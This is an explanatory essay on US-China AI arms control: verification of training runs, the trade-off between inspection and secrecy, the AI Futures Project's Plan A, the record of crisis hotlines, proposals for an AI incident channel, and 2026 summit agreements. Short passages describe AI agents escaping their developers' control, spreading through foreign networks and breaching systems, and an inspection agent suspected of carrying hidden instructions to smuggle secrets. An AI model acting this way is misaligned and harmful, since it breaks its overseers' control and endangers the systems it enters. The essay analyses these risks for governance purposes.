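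In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check training records. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model they were working on, with a digital fingerprint that would expose any later change. The developer would keep a record of the data and settings that led from one copy to the next. An inspector would pick a few stretches of the run, repeat the calculations and compare the results. Shavit's scheme also needs somebody to track the chips, because a developer could otherwise do a forbidden run on hardware the inspector doesn't know about.

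Simpler methods might be enough at declared sites. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work alongside staff, question them and examine the hardware. It compares hiding a training run there to getting a plane off a runway without air-traffic control noticing. The comparison is fair for declared sites, but a state that wanted to cheat would look for a site that inspectors didn't know about.

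Combining three methods that each have a 40% chance of catching a secret project in time would raise the chance to 78% if they failed independently. Their failures would probably be linked, though, because a government that hides a data centre from satellites will also keep it out of the sales records and choose its staff carefully.

### When inspection exposes secrets

An arms race wastes money that both sides could save by agreeing to stop, yet states have rarely limited their arms. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that an agreement needs enough inspection to show that nobody is cheating, but the same inspection can show an enemy where to strike or how to catch up. If one side needs more inspection than the other can safely allow, they cannot reach an agreement, even if neither intends to cheat.

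Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three very different settings: Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the arms race between the great powers before the Second World War, and the Cold War. Iraq feared that inspectors would help the United States choose targets. Technology can ease the trade-off. Once satellites let the superpowers count each other's missile silos without entering the country, they could agree on the first limits on long-range missiles, in 1972.

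Gan's example of a pause can illustrate the trade-off for AI. In that example, a mutual pause was worth 1.5 more to each country than racing, and a 32% chance of timely detection was enough to deter cheating. If we ignore the cost of monitoring and assume that every ten percentage points of detection expose secrets worth 0.5 to the inspected country, reaching 32% exposes secrets worth 1.6, so the country would rather race. A method that exposed half as much would reduce the loss to 0.8, and the agreement would leave the country 0.7 better off than racing.

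The trade-off is much milder for chips than for research. Counting a country's chips reveals how much computing power it has, which a rival can roughly estimate anyway. It also reveals where to attack, which would worry a government that expects sabotage. But an inspector who reads a company's code could give away years of work, and a stolen model is as good as the original. It makes sense to begin with chips and data centres and leave research until inspectors have better ways to protect secrets.

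One such way is to do the checking on a computer that never leaves the developer's building and reports only whether the developer has broken a rule. Both governments would have to trust that computer, so they might build it together from parts that either could pick at random and take apart to inspect.

AI Frontiers also suggests letting AI agents read a company's records to check whether AI development is under control. An agent could read far more material than a human inspector, and the company could watch the inspectors delete the agent afterwards. Both sides would be relying on the agent's honesty, but the company might suspect that it had hidden instructions to smuggle secrets out, and the inspectors might suspect that the company had tricked it.

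The two countries could work on these tools before they agree on any limits. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) weighs the benefits of joint research against the risk of leaking secrets or advancing dangerous capabilities, and finds that verification may be one of the areas better suited to cooperation. American and Chinese engineers could design a sealed inspection computer together without showing each other how to train a model.

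The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, makes a similar case for sharing safety tests and safeguards. It argues that the next breakthrough in these could just as well come from China, though the United States may be ahead now. It adds that China already requires developers to register and test their models, and that this has not dramatically slowed innovation. An agreement could build on the resulting records, though American inspectors would still have to find out what developers had not registered.

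### Plan A

A more radical answer to the trade-off is to give up most of the secrets. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the well-known AI 2027 scenario, proposed this in July 2026 in Plan A, its plan for the United States and China. The group's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation and not a forecast. In its scenario, the two governments delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

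Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as basically an arms control deal. The two countries regulate advanced AI jointly, so that each can take the time to make its systems safe without worrying that the other is cutting corners. According to the news summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the main parts are as follows:

- Auditors keep track of 98.5% of AI chips at approved sites.
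- AI advances rapidly in the early 2030s, under these controls.
- In the mid-2030s, development pauses at models as capable as human geniuses, and researchers use the time to work on alignment.
- Millions of these models then go into use.

The verification is meant to work even if the two governments don't trust each other. The technology would take one to two years to develop. The plan assumes that governments have about ten years before someone could build up large amounts of computing power that nobody can track.

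Openness about research lets each country keep its own regulator. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* explains that the regulators could see each other's rules and negotiate until the rules were equally strict. A central regulator would have to either see secrets it couldn't share or stick to crude limits, such as caps on computing power. Openness should also reduce the reward for racing, because competitors could quickly copy any advance.

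A country that thinks it is ahead has the most to lose from this. After meeting Xi Jinping in September, President Trump said that the United States was leading China by at least a year and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In Fearon's terms, a deal may still exist, but China would have to offer something in return for the lead. One reader who found a critique of Plan A by the research group Forethought persuasive wanted to know how to reach a deal that would preserve the current balance of power.

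The other 1.5% of chips, which would be untracked, may also be a serious gap. The tracked chips would outnumber them by about 66 to 1. But if the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, the untracked chips could do after about four years what all the tracked chips could do at the start. With help from published research, a secret project could then build something that no one could have built when the agreement began, although it would not be ahead of the legal projects, which would also have improved.

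How much this matters depends on how quickly a cheating country could gain a decisive advantage, which the same reader of Forethought's critique thought was unclear. The reader also asked whether the plan should slow chip production, which would help with Gan's shrinking response window too.

Governments could begin the verification work now, since it doesn't commit them to a treaty. If the work takes two years, a government that waits for a treaty before starting will have an agreement it can't check until the work is done.

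### Why a hotline may go unanswered

Agreements of this kind would take years to negotiate, and an accident could happen in the meantime. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union dealt with this danger separately from arms control.

In 1962 the American and Soviet governments had no fast way to talk. The Soviet ambassador in Washington later recalled giving urgent telegrams to a messenger and hoping he wouldn't stop to chat with a girl on the way to the telegraph office (Ruhl 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*). After the Cuban missile crisis, the two countries agreed in 1963 to set up a direct line for written messages, which they used dozens of times (Freeman and McFarland 2026, *Seatbelts for Speeders*). In 1971 they also agreed to tell each other about nuclear accidents.

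The United States and China have had a line between their leaders since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. Freeman and McFarland describe what happened when American officials tried to reach Chinese ones in a crisis, by these lines or other means:

| Year | Event | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by accident | President Jiang refuses President Clinton's call for several days |
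| 2001 | An American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collide | The foreign ministry takes 12 hours to answer the US ambassador |
| 2016 | A Chinese ship seizes an American underwater drone | The ship acknowledges radio messages, then ignores them |
| 2020 | China fears a surprise American attack before the election | A Chinese general takes the call, and his American counterpart reassures him |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House, visits Taiwan | Senior American defence officials can't reach their counterparts |
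| 2023 | The United States shoots down a Chinese balloon | The defence minister refuses the call |

Chinese experts give several reasons. Some compare crisis channels to seatbelts for speeders, because the channels make it safer for the United States to operate close to China, which Beijing wants to stop. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that Washington and Moscow were evenly matched, whereas China is weaker than the United States and can't safely be as open. Chinese officials below the top leadership also have little authority to speak to a foreign government, so nobody answers until the leaders have settled on a position, which can take days.

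Silence can be rational if a crisis resembles the game of Chicken, because a driver who can't hear the other's warnings is harder to scare into swerving. Freeman and McFarland note that Chinese strategists write about crises as chances to show resolve and gain leverage. The 2020 call was different because China feared an attack that the United States wasn't planning, and both sides wanted China to learn the truth.

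Many AI accidents would be more like the 2020 case. If an American company lost control of an agent that then spread through Chinese networks, both governments would want to stop it, and China would gain little by ignoring a call explaining how. But an agent in a Chinese military network might look like an attack, and China might then stop answering calls, as it has before.

### What a line for AI incidents would need

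The existing military line is too slow for AI incidents. Karson and Koh report in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that either side must give 48 hours' notice to set up a call. OpenAI's September incident lasted less than three hours, which was still slow by the company's own rules. The people who answer the existing lines also lack the expertise to judge what an AI incident means.

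Technical expertise matters because a state's assurances alone are weak evidence. Suppose China finds an American AI agent in a military network and thinks it equally likely that someone sent it or that its developer lost control of it. Washington says it was an accident, but an attacker would say the same. Suppose also that the United States would hand over the details needed to stop the agent 90% of the time after a real accident, but only 20% of the time after an attack. China can then be 82% sure that it was an accident if the details arrive, but only 11% sure if they don't.

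A badly run incident line can do harm. If American officials stay silent because the company involved hasn't told them anything, China may take the silence as a sign of guilt. OpenAI once took 84 days to notify an Australian agency of a breach by its agents. An incident line needs domestic rules that make developers report quickly, although Karson and Koh think the two countries should set up the line without waiting for such rules to mature.

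Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end of the line with technical help from CAISI, the government's AI testing office. China's foreign ministry could run the other end with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI. They prefer civilian agencies because political quarrels tend to disrupt military contacts first. They would limit the line to shared dangers, such as malfunctions, loss of control and theft by criminals. Accusations that one government attacked the other would go through other channels, which should make it easier for each side to answer a call.

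The two sides also have to agree in advance on what counts as an incident. Karson and Koh's definition requires a distinct event that endangers lives or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. An agent quietly entering a ministry's computers and damaging nothing might not meet that definition, though it could easily start a crisis. A safer definition would include any unauthorised entry into another government's systems.

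Regular use would show whether the line works and let the people at each end get to know each other. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue in which the two countries would routinely share information and review incidents. They base it on the countries' talks on safety at sea, which have run since 1998. Reviews would also partly answer the complaint about seatbelts, because a government whose AI kept causing accidents would have to keep explaining them.

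Written messages may suit China better than calls. Freeman and McFarland cite Ruhl's suggestion that the recipient could acknowledge a message without formally replying. A junior official could then confirm that Beijing had the information while the leadership was still deciding what to say.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University recommends a smaller first step in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). The relevant agencies would name emergency contacts, and this arrangement could develop into a fuller system over time. In both China and the United States, companies and universities have most of the knowledge about advanced AI while governments have the authority, so the contacts would need quick access to outside experts. Xiao notes that a Chinese company's open model helped contain OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face.

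### What the United States and China agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* still described this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the United States and China. It is a political statement with no inspections or penalties, and it doesn't cover AI that interprets radar signals or advises the person deciding whether to fire.

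Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He wants the two countries to agree on more detailed red lines, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry said the two presidents had agreed to start a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The White House's list of outcomes, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), didn't mention AI. Bessent said future talks would produce a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

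The September summit in Washington went further, and this time the two governments' accounts matched. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) both report that the countries set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round due by November, and agreed to establish a communication channel for AI incidents. China's foreign ministry also said the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News.

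Neither government promised to limit chips, training or research. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

The dialogue grew out of trade negotiations. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng lead it and had held a first session by late September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Their leadership gives the dialogue access to the top of both governments but not much AI expertise. Asia Society notes that the Treasury has traditionally had little to do with AI and that Bessent's staff is small. It adds that the previous dialogue, held in Geneva in 2024, relied on generalist diplomats and did not continue after the change of president.

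Bessent said on November 10 that he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The two governments have promised a channel but will not have built one until they settle those points.

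Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. AsiaOne reports that Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. The Chinese account in Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), is more general and reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control at all times. Bessent's version would extend the 2024 statement well beyond nuclear weapons. But it doesn't specify how much human involvement is enough, so an officer who approves a hundred AI-selected targets in an hour would satisfy it.

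The new American chip restrictions took effect on the day of the meeting. Xiao had warned in September against imposing sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. From an American point of view, the restrictions protect the lead Trump doesn't want to share. They are compatible with talks that are only about accidents and misuse, but would be much harder to reconcile with talks about a joint slowdown.

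### Agreements that include more countries

On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, so it would be hard to prove that a signatory had broken the testing promise. The promise about alerts is clearer, since a company that waited months to report a serious breach would arguably be violating it.

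On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. The appeal is not binding, because a secretary-general can't make rules for states.

China's stated position is close to his. In September, a foreign ministry spokesman said the UN should have a central role in AI governance and called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues that a few technological powers should not govern AI as a closed club. She adds that China wouldn't accept a passive role in a US-designed system of risk assessment.

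Karson and Koh prefer to start with two countries because the United States and China lead in advanced AI and a small group can agree faster. Sun's proposal for the nuclear statement could satisfy both views. The two governments would work out the details between themselves, then bring in the other nuclear powers and the UN. They could set up an incident line the same way and have it working before nearly 200 governments began negotiating who else should join.
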